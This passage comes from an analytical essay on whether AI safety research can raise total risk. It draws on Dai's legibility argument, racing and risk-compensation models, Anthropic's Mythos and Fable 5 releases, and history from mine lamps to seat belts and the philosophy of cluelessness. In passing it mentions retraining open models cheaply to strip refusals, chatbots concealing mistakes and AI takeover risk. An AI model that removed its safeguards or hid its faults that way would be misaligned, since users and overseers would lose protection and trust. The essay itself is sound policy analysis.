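Wei Dai builds a general argument on this possibility in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow a release until it appears solved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot, so that they may well allow the release anyway. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, because it brings forward the release of very powerful AI and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Dai also argues that making an illegible problem legible is "almost as good as solving it", since leaders will then wait for a solution.

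Dai's examples of legible problems include chatbots that help terrorists build biological weapons and chatbots that say they want to exterminate humanity. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most people will not recognise them as real problems. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the concentration of power that could follow if advanced AI made very large organisations more efficient, and the risk that AI systems will make catastrophic philosophical mistakes.

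On this view, a project can go from helpful to harmful without any change in the research. Work on an obscure problem does good, but if leaders come to see that problem as serious while others remain obscure, further progress on it may speed up a release. Dai therefore wants researchers to change direction when this happens.

The argument depends on what the company would have done without the research. Let g be the probability that it would have held the product back until someone solved the visible problem. If it would have waited, the research prevents no harm from that problem, because no product would have shipped with it. The research merely costs time, which raises the probability of catastrophe by some amount, c. If the company would have released the product anyway, the research costs no time and lowers the probability of catastrophe by b. Then:

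expected reduction in risk = (1 − g) × b − g × c

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 2 percentage points and c is 0.5. If g is 50%, the research lowers the risk by 0.75 points. If g is 90%, it raises the risk by 0.25 points. The two effects balance when g is 80%, so the research can be worth doing even if the company would probably have waited.

Several commenters doubt that g is high. One recalls that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another discusses Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic prompted Dai's post. The commenter argues that without Carlsmith's work, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. In that case, g would be close to zero and the work would be almost entirely beneficial.

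Dai answers that the argument still applies to whichever problems actually hold up releases. That is right, but it narrows the argument a good deal. The argument counts against work on filters for biological weapons if companies refuse to release a model without them, but not against work on a form of deception that executives know about and are willing to overlook.

The harm from lost time, c, may also be small. Extra months reduce the risk from illegible problems only if somebody uses them to work on those problems, and Dai thinks the problems are neglected. Delay would help more if many people were working on them, or if it gave others time to notice them.

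Christiano's defence of human feedback training provides another reply. Solving a legible problem, such as getting today's models to behave, may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one, such as supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A commenter adds that researchers often make the fastest progress once a problem is visible, because they can then run experiments on it. Researchers who followed Dai's advice would leave a problem just as it became easier to work on.

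Much of the disagreement may be about which problems leaders understand. One commenter suspects that many safety researchers accept Dai's logic but think executives don't yet grasp the technical problems those researchers work on. If so, they and Dai could agree on the principle and still choose very different projects.

### Safety that the market supplies

Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion by asking who pays for the work. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because customers, governments and the press all want AI systems that behave acceptably, which gives companies good commercial reasons to provide them. Much less money goes into keeping dangerous technologies from spreading, because that benefits everybody but earns little for those doing it. He advises people to work on what the market neglects, especially governance, and believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI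 and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely.

Nielsen argues that alignment can spread dangerous knowledge even though an aligned model can refuse to help design a virus, because other people will build versions that don't refuse. Armies, intelligence agencies and open-source developers will want different limits, and can use the same training techniques to set them. Removing limits can also be cheap. Nielsen cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. He compares the problem to fire safety, which takes much more than making matches safe.

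Esvelt's finding applies to models that anyone can download and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can keep its filters in place, so this part of the argument is weaker for such models, at least until someone steals or reproduces them.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a single superintelligent system might dominate all others. Alignment would then be the main aim after all, because everything would depend on that system's goals. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and that the market would still supply plenty of it. He adds that alignment work has probably both brought such a system closer and made a single system less likely to dominate, and he concedes that the issue is "genuinely very complicated".

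The argument also has an internal tension, as does the claim that RLHF was inevitable. If companies would pay for the research anyway, one more researcher changes both the benefit and the harm very little. That is a good reason to work on something else, but not to think the researcher is doing serious harm. Nielsen's harsher conclusion is easier to defend when applied to the people who pioneered a method than to someone who joins a large team today.

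The market also supplies some kinds of alignment better than others. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude, but may never notice that it conceals its mistakes. Companies have less reason to pay for research on faults that customers can't see, so Nielsen's advice to work on what the market neglects would favour it.

### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

Some critics fear that safety research without regulation slows only careful companies, and they expect small delays to add up. A careful company uses computing power to test its model and retrains the model if it fails. A reckless rival does neither, and its better models attract investment and help build their successors, which widens the gap. Even without this feedback, a safeguard that slows the careful company by 10% would put it 3.6 months behind after three years.

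*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. This suggests that a careful company may stop being careful if it falls behind. But the participants were playing a simplified game, so the results don't show how much risk a real company would accept.

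The argument applies best to research that gives careful companies more to do. Research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper has the opposite effect, because it helps companies that use the safeguard keep up with competitors. Some safety work also makes a product more attractive, as it did with ChatGPT. Anthropic restricts some of its releases, yet METR found that the company's progress was accelerating, so caution has evidently not slowed it much.

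Regulation also depends on technical research. A government cannot require companies to pass a test that nobody has invented, and it can more easily impose a cheap safeguard than an expensive one. So even someone who thinks safety research is harmful without regulation might want more of it now, if regulation is likely to follow. If regulation is unlikely, the critics have a stronger case for moving money from research to politics.

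### Formal models

Economists and AI researchers have studied these incentives with mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that are each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

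A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the result is:

probability of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build AI first, each of which can gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, µ is how much capability matters relative to safety precautions in deciding who wins, and e is how much each team dislikes a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the probability of disaster is zero if µ is at least as large as e × n. With two teams, an e of 1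 and a µ of 1, the probability is 50%. A third team would raise it to 67%.

Suppose research cuts the competitive penalty for safety in this model by a third, so that the team with the highest value of c − ⅔s wins. Only the size of capability relative to the penalty matters, so this has the same effect as raising µ from 1 to 1.5. The probability of disaster with two teams falls from 50% to 25%. Reducing the penalty always helps here because each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't respond by building something more dangerous.

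The model also implies that publishing evaluation scores can increase risk, because teams can use them to see who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take the most care when nobody knows this. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster in the original two-team example rises from 50% to 67%.

Cheaper safety can do harm if the developer chooses how capable its AI will be. *Notes on risk compensation* uses a model with only one developer, which shows that the effect doesn't require a race. Let S be the amount of safety research and C the capability the developer chooses. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C ÷ S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety research. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and any other outcome at C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the AI. It tries to maximise:

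expected value = exp(−C ÷ S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is less than k. Suppose k is 1 and no developer can build or sell anything with a C above 3, whatever the risk.

| Safety research, S | Chosen capability, C | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

Doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the probability of catastrophe from 39% to 53%. The developer could have kept C at 1 and cut the risk to 22%, but it prefers a much more capable system despite the higher risk. Doubling S again, from 4 to 8, lowers the probability to 31%. The developer would now like a C of 7 but can't go above 3, so it can't trade the extra safety for capability.

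The two cases differ in whether fear of a catastrophe is holding the developer back. If it is, safety research can make the developer bolder. If the developer is already going as far as money and technology allow, the research only makes the result safer. The question about Dai's argument also depended on whether the company would have held back without the research.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues of how competing companies trade safety against performance. In the model, companies that accept more risk can build better-performing systems and are more likely to win. A safety breakthrough lets them perform better at the same risk, and competition can push them to use the whole benefit for performance, so that risk doesn't fall. Once companies reach a "performance boundary", beyond which improvement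 is prohibitively expensive, further safety progress always reduces risk. A small breakthrough may therefore achieve nothing while a large one helps. Safety research may also be most useful when companies care little about safety, because they are then already at the boundary.

Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a breakthrough would increase the total risk. In their model this happens only under a particular rule for deciding who wins, and only if the breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance. The one-developer model also assumes that research helps at every level, since the same S applies whatever C is. A safeguard that works only on models of today's ability gives the developer no reason to build a much more capable one. So the risk of backfiring is greatest when a developer has held off building a system because it seemed too dangerous, and the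 research makes that system look safe enough.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thinks AI companies show so little restraint that safety research is straightforwardly good for now. The post's writer broadly agrees, but expects safety concerns to restrain companies more as AI becomes more dangerous. Companies also take time to respond to safety research, and the research reduces risk until they do. None of these models includes capability spillovers. If the same research also raised the limit on C, it could do harm even when a developer was already at that limit.

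### From Claude Mythos to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos models reveal more than Claude Opus 4 about whether the company was holding back, because it publicly withheld the first of them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it could not release the model to the public because hackers might use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations that protect important software. The programme grew in early June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet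 built.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class, to everyone. When a user asks about certain dangerous topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the company had made the safeguards overcautious so it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Selected organisations received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

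Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is a clear example of safety work clearing the way for a release. Anthropic named a danger, withheld a model because of it, and then released Fable 5, a similar model, with safeguards against that danger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this took less than three months. The safeguards covered hacking and sensitive biology but left Fable 5's other abilities in place, and Anthropic called it the best model on nearly every test it had run, including tests of software engineering. The release therefore gave everyone, including programmers who build AI, a better assistant sooner, but it also exposed the public sooner to any faults that nobody had recognised.

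It is less clear how much sooner the safeguards allowed Anthropic to release the model. Without them, it might have kept adding organisations to Project Glasswing and waited months to release a model of this class to the public. This is plausible because it had already waited two months. But it had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic had said only days before the release that adequate safeguards did not yet exist. Perhaps its engineers finished them very quickly, or perhaps the company decided to accept safeguards it would have rejected in April. In the second case, it might eventually have released the model with even weaker safeguards if these had not been available.

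Without the safeguards, Anthropic might have delayed the release. In that case, the people who built them brought the release forward and prevented no hacking by the public during the would-be delay, because the public would not have had the model. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, their work made the release safer without speeding it up.

The benefit of waiting longer also depended on how close other companies were to releasing similar models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the restricted release gave defenders time to fix weaknesses before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. If a rival had been about to release a comparable model without safeguards, withholding Fable 5 would have delayed public access to such a model only until the rival's release, and the public would have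 received a more dangerous product. If no rival was close, a longer delay would have given defenders more time but kept a powerful programming assistant out of general use.

The safeguards also made later releases easier. Anthropic was using them, together with classifiers that detect dangerous requests, to give more defenders access to Mythos 5. Each improvement lets the company offer more of Mythos 5's abilities to more people at what it considers an acceptable risk, as a developer that is holding back does in the one-developer model. To know whether the total risk rose as a result, someone would need to measure how often the safeguards fail and how much harm the newly available abilities do.

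## Earlier technologies in which safety devices widened use

Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's safeguards raised or lowered the total risk from its models. But coal mines, railways and cars have decades of records on both use and harm, and all acquired safety devices that made it easier to do something dangerous. We can use their histories to see how often the extra use cancelled the extra safety.

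### When wider use outweighs lower risk

The total harm from an activity is a product:

total harm = amount of use × harm per unit of use

Suppose a coalfield produces a million tons a year, and ten miners die for every million tons. A new lamp halves the death rate to five per million tons. If output doubles, ten miners still die each year, and if it triples, fifteen die. When risk per use halves, use must more than double before total harm rises. Smaller cuts in risk are easier to offset. A 25% increase in use offsets a 20% cut in risk, while offsetting a 90% cut takes ten times the use.

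A rise in deaths after a safety device arrives doesn't prove that the device caused it. If output in this coalfield would have tripled anyway, thirty miners a year would have died without the lamp, and it saved fifteen of them. Anyone who blames the lamp has to show that it caused the extra digging.

### The Davy lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which a candle flame can ignite. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys in 1812. Three years later the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed a flame in wire gauze, which let light out but kept the flame from igniting the gas outside. According to *Safety Underground* (James, 2015), the lamp raised production by allowing miners to work deeper seams, which held more gas.

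In 1829 the mining engineer John Buddle told a House of Lords committee that the safety lamp had let owners reopen old collieries and work mines that he thought could not otherwise have existed (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*). The lamp cost five or six shillings. Before it, the only alternative to a naked flame was the steel mill, which gave a feeble light by throwing off sparks, was exhausting to operate and could itself cause an explosion. Buddle believed the lamp had greatly reduced explosions of the old kind. But over 34 years, a little under half of them with the lamp, the average loss of life had been "nearly about the same" with the lamp as without it, which he attributed to the more dangerous mines.

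Later writers dramatized the story. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a Victorian history of mining law, says Buddle told the committee that more people had died since the lamp was introduced than in a similar period before it, which is not what the transcript records. The same book gives better evidence that deaths rose. A House of Commons committee of 1835 counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before safety lamps and 538 in the 18 years after, a 20% increase that it attributed to higher output, larger workings and gassier seams.

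The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate figures, and many counties sent none. Its count may also exaggerate the increase, because deaths before the lamp were more likely to go unrecorded. Early in the century, owners often buried accident victims without any inquiry, and inquests became common only from about 1814. *Coal Mines Inspection* puts British production at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816, or an average of about 12.5 million a year if growth was steady. Production kept growing after 1816, so its later average was more than 20% higher. Unless the missing returns were very different, deaths per ton probably fell.

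James finds a much clearer improvement in the north-east. Deaths per million tons rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined slowly, apart from a jump in 1844 when an explosion at Haswell killed 95. This is compatible with Buddle's account, which described total deaths.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the lamp. In 1813 Buddle thought that about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute was as much as a mine could usefully have, but by 1829 he wanted 18,000 in one of his collieries. Better ventilation must have saved some of the lives that people credit to Davy. When the 1835 committee watched tests of every known lamp design, gas exploded in all but one. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* reproduces a journalist's opinion that the lamp's poor light was indirectly killing many miners. Scientific American's *English Mine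 Explosions*, another old report, claimed that explosions had greatly increased since the lamp's introduction, and blamed ignorant and careless miners.

That last explanation, that miners became careless, implies that the lamp made existing mines more dangerous. Under Buddle's explanation, owners opened gassier mines, so the old mines could have become safer while the total number of deaths stayed the same. The evidence for Buddle's explanation is better, since he knew the mines and named the work that the lamp had made possible. He also told the Lords that sinking a pit could cost more than £30,000 and that nobody would insure it, so an owner had his own reasons to leave a very gassy seam alone until he had a safer light. The lamp clearly widened mining, but it is unproven whether it increased the total number of deaths.

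### European coal after 1850

Later mining records are more complete. Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* covers a period with no great new invention in mining, when better lamps, fans and similar devices improved safety. Europe's coal output grew sevenfold. The risk of a fatal accident fell by 50–75% everywhere except Prussia, where it began to fall only in the 1880s. Output per worker also rose, but far too little to explain the growth in output, so the workforce must have grown several times over. Total deaths therefore probably rose, even though each miner was much safer.

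In French coal mining, the fall in deaths per ton almost exactly offset the growth in output. Accidents killed 169 miners in 1885 and almost the same number around 1900, although the industry employed two-thirds more miners by then. Annual output rose from 18 million tons to 33 million by 1903, while deaths per ton fell by about 45%.

Firedamp explosions caused 42 of the 169 deaths in 1885, and deaths of this kind then fell by three-quarters. Because the total stayed steady, deaths from roof falls and all other causes must have risen from 127 to nearly 160. Better lamps and ventilation reduced the number of explosion deaths even as the industry grew, but that growth produced more of the accidents they could not prevent.

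Murray and Silvestre say that lamps and ventilation also made miners more productive, though indirectly. They do not estimate how much of the extra coal was due to safety devices, and growing industries would have wanted more coal anyway. The French figures therefore show that wider use cancelled out the reduction in risk, but they do not show that safety devices caused the wider use.

### Railway brakes and couplers

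Many workers used to die on American freight railways. Men stepped between moving cars to join them and rode on the roofs to work the brakes by hand. In the late 1880s the railways began fitting automatic couplers and air brakes, which the driver could apply to the whole train. Congress made both compulsory in 1893. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the railways wanted these devices for productivity as well as safety. Air brakes made longer and heavier trains practical.

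Aldrich gives annual death rates for trainmen. The row for other causes comes from subtracting coupling and braking deaths from the total.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls and overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The deaths that the devices targeted fell by 44% between 1889 and 1901, but the overall rate fell by only 14% because other deaths rose and cancelled nearly half the gain. This would be expected if railways used better brakes to run faster and heavier trains, but the economy could be a simpler explanation. Other deaths fell until 1895, when the economy was depressed, and rose during the recovery. Aldrich notes that safety in later decades got worse in booms, when companies worked their equipment to the limit and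 hired many new people.

British trainmen's deaths from all causes roughly halved over the same years, so the American rise did not happen on every railway. But British railways are a poor control group because they carried less freight and had better signals. Aldrich gives no figures for traffic or the number of trainmen, so we cannot calculate deaths per ton of freight or total deaths from his table. The brakes and couplers evidently saved the lives they were designed to save, but the claim that they led railways to take more risk elsewhere is still only a reasonable guess.

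### Peltzman and his critics

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. A driver who feels safer, for example, may drive faster or closer to the car in front without travelling any further than before. The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman. The first national car safety rules in the United States, from 1966, required seat belts and other devices in every new car. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices, but Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

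Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the car safety rules and compared the estimate with the actual number. He found that the rules saved some lives inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. The benefit was smaller than expected partly because car buyers would have demanded some of the safety anyway. He argued that the rest of the shortfall came from how drivers responded to the devices.

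Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the rules was clearly open to challenge. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted it with studies that had found substantially fewer deaths in crashes. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but the devices' direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no such compensation.

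A better test came from seat belt laws, which American states adopted at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every state for 1983–1997. A belt can't protect a pedestrian or a cyclist, so it can affect them only by changing how people drive. If belts made drivers reckless, more people outside cars should have died as belt use rose. They found no significant increase in those deaths, and fewer deaths inside cars. They also explained why some earlier studies had found the opposite. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belts can look harmful in a simple comparison. The changes in the law let them separate the effect of belts from that of danger.

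They nevertheless calculated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500–3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Risk compensation too small to detect among pedestrians could explain some of the difference, or the government's estimate could have been too high.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) is the main later study supporting Peltzman. The researchers followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years, during which about 270 switched to a car with an airbag and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, but they had no data on speed. Their original sample contained only 16 accidents with clear injuries or worse.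 Engineers expected early airbags to prevent about a fifth of injuries, or three or four cases in this sample, which is far too few to distinguish from chance.

In their review *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) contrast studies of crashes, which credit seat belts with preventing 40–60% of deaths, with studies of whole states, which find about 10%. They trust the lower figure because crash reports omit trips that ended safely, and so can't show whether belts change the chance of crashing. The contrast is partly misleading, since a belt could halve the wearer's risk of dying in a crash while a law that persuades a fifth of drivers to wear one cuts total deaths by far less. But the review also reports that a 2024 study with 22 more years of data agrees with Cohen and Einav.

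Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student to redo it. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* he still defends the theory that people respond to safety rules by taking more risk, and says the remaining argument is about how much more. The evidence is best for seat belts, where the added risk seems too small to cancel the benefit.

Cohen and Einav still found no clear trend in the number of road deaths between 1983 and 1997, because Americans drove more even as deaths per mile fell. As in the French mines, growth offset the improvement in safety, although hardly anyone drives further because their car has a seat belt.

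### What carries over to AI

A safeguard that allows an AI release to go ahead is more like the Davy lamp than the seat belt. Few people refused to drive because cars lacked seat belts, but gas had kept mine owners out of whole seams until the lamp let them in. Safety research can similarly embolden a cautious developer in the formal models.

Mines also separated the people who chose the risk from most of those who suffered it. Colliery owners risked their money on decisions that could kill their miners. A driver who speeds, by contrast, may die in the crash, which limits how much risk compensation most drivers will accept. An AI company's executives would share in a global catastrophe, but most of the smaller harms would fall on strangers. Making the people who choose the risk pay for the harm can help. Aldrich attributes the long decline in American workplace accidents largely to laws passed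 from 1908 onwards that made employers pay for them. The cost to the company of a railway worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000, and large firms suddenly took an interest in guards and safer machines.

All these industries could learn from their accidents, because each accident killed a limited number of people and left others to investigate, but they learned slowly. The 1835 committee recommended no laws. After the Haswell explosion, the government sent the scientists Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell, who proposed drawing the gas out of mines through special pipes. According to James, a political row over the cost led to their report being set aside.

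The history of coal dust is worse, because decades of progress against firedamp did not protect French miners from a danger that experts had dismissed. Murray and Silvestre describe how an explosion in 1875, in a French mine thought to be free of firedamp, led investigators to suspect the dust. Two respected French scientists then wrongly concluded that dust could not explode without firedamp. Prussian tests in the 1880s showed that some kinds could, but French researchers continued to accept the scientists' conclusion until 1906, when an explosion at Courrières killed 1,099 miners.

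France could correct the mistake after Courrières, but no one could correct one after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people. Wider use still adds to the total risk in nearly the same way. If each new system has a small probability p of causing such a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of n systems causes one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p while the total is small. Halving p therefore allows about twice as many systems for the same risk.

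A coalfield with twice its neighbour's death rate will soon record more deaths, but nobody can read p, the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, from the record. If p is 0.1%, ten systems will pass without catastrophe 99% of the time, and if p is 1%, they will still do so 90% of the time. Smaller accidents can provide warnings, but only about dangers they share with the larger one. The French, for example, had learned little about coal dust from firedamp explosions.

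Many harms from AI, such as fraud, hacking and bad medical advice, are more like mine accidents because they happen repeatedly and leave victims who can be counted. Companies and governments could therefore track both use and harm per use, as mining inspectors eventually did. For these harms the earlier technologies are a fair guide, and they suggest that safety devices usually reduce the targeted harm per use, even when growth in use keeps the total from falling.

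### A biased sample

People who look for examples of safety backfiring will find the Davy lamp and Peltzman's study, because both became famous for surprising results. Few people write about a guard rail that simply worked. If five safety devices in a hundred increased total harm, a chapter could be filled with those five, and its readers would not learn that the other 95 existed. Maheshri and Winston find a similar problem in crash reports, which leave out journeys without a crash.

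Broader histories correct for this to some extent. Aldrich, writing about American workplace safety in general, reports that about 300 of every 100,000 miners died at work in 1900, compared with about nine of every 100,000 a century later. The workforce would have had to grow more than thirtyfold to cancel that improvement, and it did not. Safety devices account for only part of the decline, along with liability laws and the move from underground to surface mining, but the figures make it hard to believe that wider use normally outweighs gains in safety.

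The historical record also cannot include a technology whose first major accident left nobody to record it. And a safety device affects more than deaths at work. The coal that Davy's lamp made available helped power industry and raise living standards, but burning it filled cities with smoke and added to global warming. After two centuries, historians can make a reasonable estimate of the lamp's effect on miners' deaths per ton, but nobody has worked out whether its total effect was good or bad.

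## Cluelessness and imprecise probabilities

Historians can at least study the Davy lamp in hindsight, but a researcher deciding whether to publish a method has to judge consequences that mostly haven't happened yet. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for any action. Their debate offers precise ways to describe doubt about whether alignment research helps or harms.

### Lenman's argument

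James Lenman set out the modern form of the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A century before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, sparing her led to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims.

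Angie's case is unusual only in that we know how it ended. Any act that changes who has children, or when, changes which people exist, and those people go on to change who exists after them. Even trivial acts do this. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, and a couple who conceive even a few seconds later will almost certainly have a different child.

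Lenman used the argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) lays out his reasoning. The consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones. If only actual consequences matter, we can hardly tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we plainly can tell, so consequentialism must be false. Greaves thinks the problem extends beyond consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

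Shiller doubts that the effects of most acts last. If nature involves real chance, the generations between the bandit and Hitler were like a long shuffle of a deck of cards, where the card on top at the start hardly affects which one ends up on top. Sparing Angie made Hitler himself possible, but it may not have changed the chance that somebody like him would appear. This reply depends on whether nature does involve real chance, which physicists have not settled.

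### Effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves points out that the unforeseen good and bad effects of an act almost certainly don't cancel out, so we can't answer Lenman by assuming that they do. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000. That total could easily be larger than the good of helping one person across a road.

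The effects do cancel in expected value, however. Helping the old lady might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but refusing to help might do so too, and each story is exactly as plausible as the other. If E₁ and E₂ are two possible futures, then:

P(helping leads to E₁, refusing to E₂) = P(helping leads to E₂, refusing to E₁)

The two possibilities cancel out in the expected difference between helping and refusing, so only the foreseeable effects remain. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

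Greaves's reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, the probability that a book of unknown colour is red is 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if the options are ten different colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors also need a starting assumption of this kind to interpret medical trials, so rejecting every version of the principle would undermine those trials too.

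Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's division of cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, is more optimistic than Lenman because certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if single acts are unpredictable. This reasoning is less helpful for alignment research, since nobody has a record of the total results of many similar projects.

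### Complex cluelessness and capability spillovers

Greaves thinks a different situation, which she calls complex cluelessness, may be a real problem. It arises in a choice between two acts under three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the first act's unforeseeable consequences tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think the same of the second act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

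Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. The nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments concern different things and rest on different kinds of evidence, and no rule requires us to consider each side 50% likely when the debate is inconclusive.

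Capability spillovers fit this description well. Publishing a paper on Tuesday instead of Wednesday will change who exists in 2200, but that is simple cluelessness, which we can ignore. The paper's effect on AI development is different because there are systematic reasons to expect it. An instruction-following method may speed AI up by improving programming assistants or removing an obstacle to a release, but it also prevents accidents and may help regulators by showing that a safeguard is affordable.

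No two of these considerations are symmetrical. Providing better programming tools could speed up AI research, and there is no equally plausible story in which withholding them does so by the same mechanism. The researcher therefore can't dismiss the spillover the way she can dismiss the effects of choosing a Tuesday.

Greaves does not conclude that everyone in this position should be paralysed, and she leaves open whether the distress some altruists feel is an overreaction. Ordinary decisions, such as which degree to take or whether to give up caffeine, also meet her three conditions, and most people make them without much distress. However, someone who gives up caffeine soon finds out whether they sleep better, while nobody will ever observe the total effect of publishing an alignment method.

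### A range instead of a number

One response to complex cluelessness is to represent a belief with a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single number. Elga (2010) rejects this idea in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* but illustrates its appeal. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend any single probability, such as 54%, that the next object will be toothpaste. A range such as 10–80% seems easier to defend. The evidence is too thin to support a single number, even with more computing power.

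An example from a forum discussion applies this to AI. Jane is deciding whether to join DeepMind's safety team. She is confident that speeding up AI would be bad, but her probability that taking the job would speed it up is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the job does 1 unit of harm if it speeds AI up and 1 unit of good if it doesn't, while staying away is worth 0. If p is the probability of a speed-up, then:

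expected value of the job = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

This runs from +0.2 when p is 0.4 to −0.2 when p is 0.6. Now suppose the job also brings some benefit that is certain, whatever happens to the speed of AI:

| Sure benefit | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

With a sure benefit of 0.1, the range still runs from below zero to above it, so Jane can't say that the job is better than staying away. If the sure benefit is 0.25, the job is better at every probability she considers reasonable.

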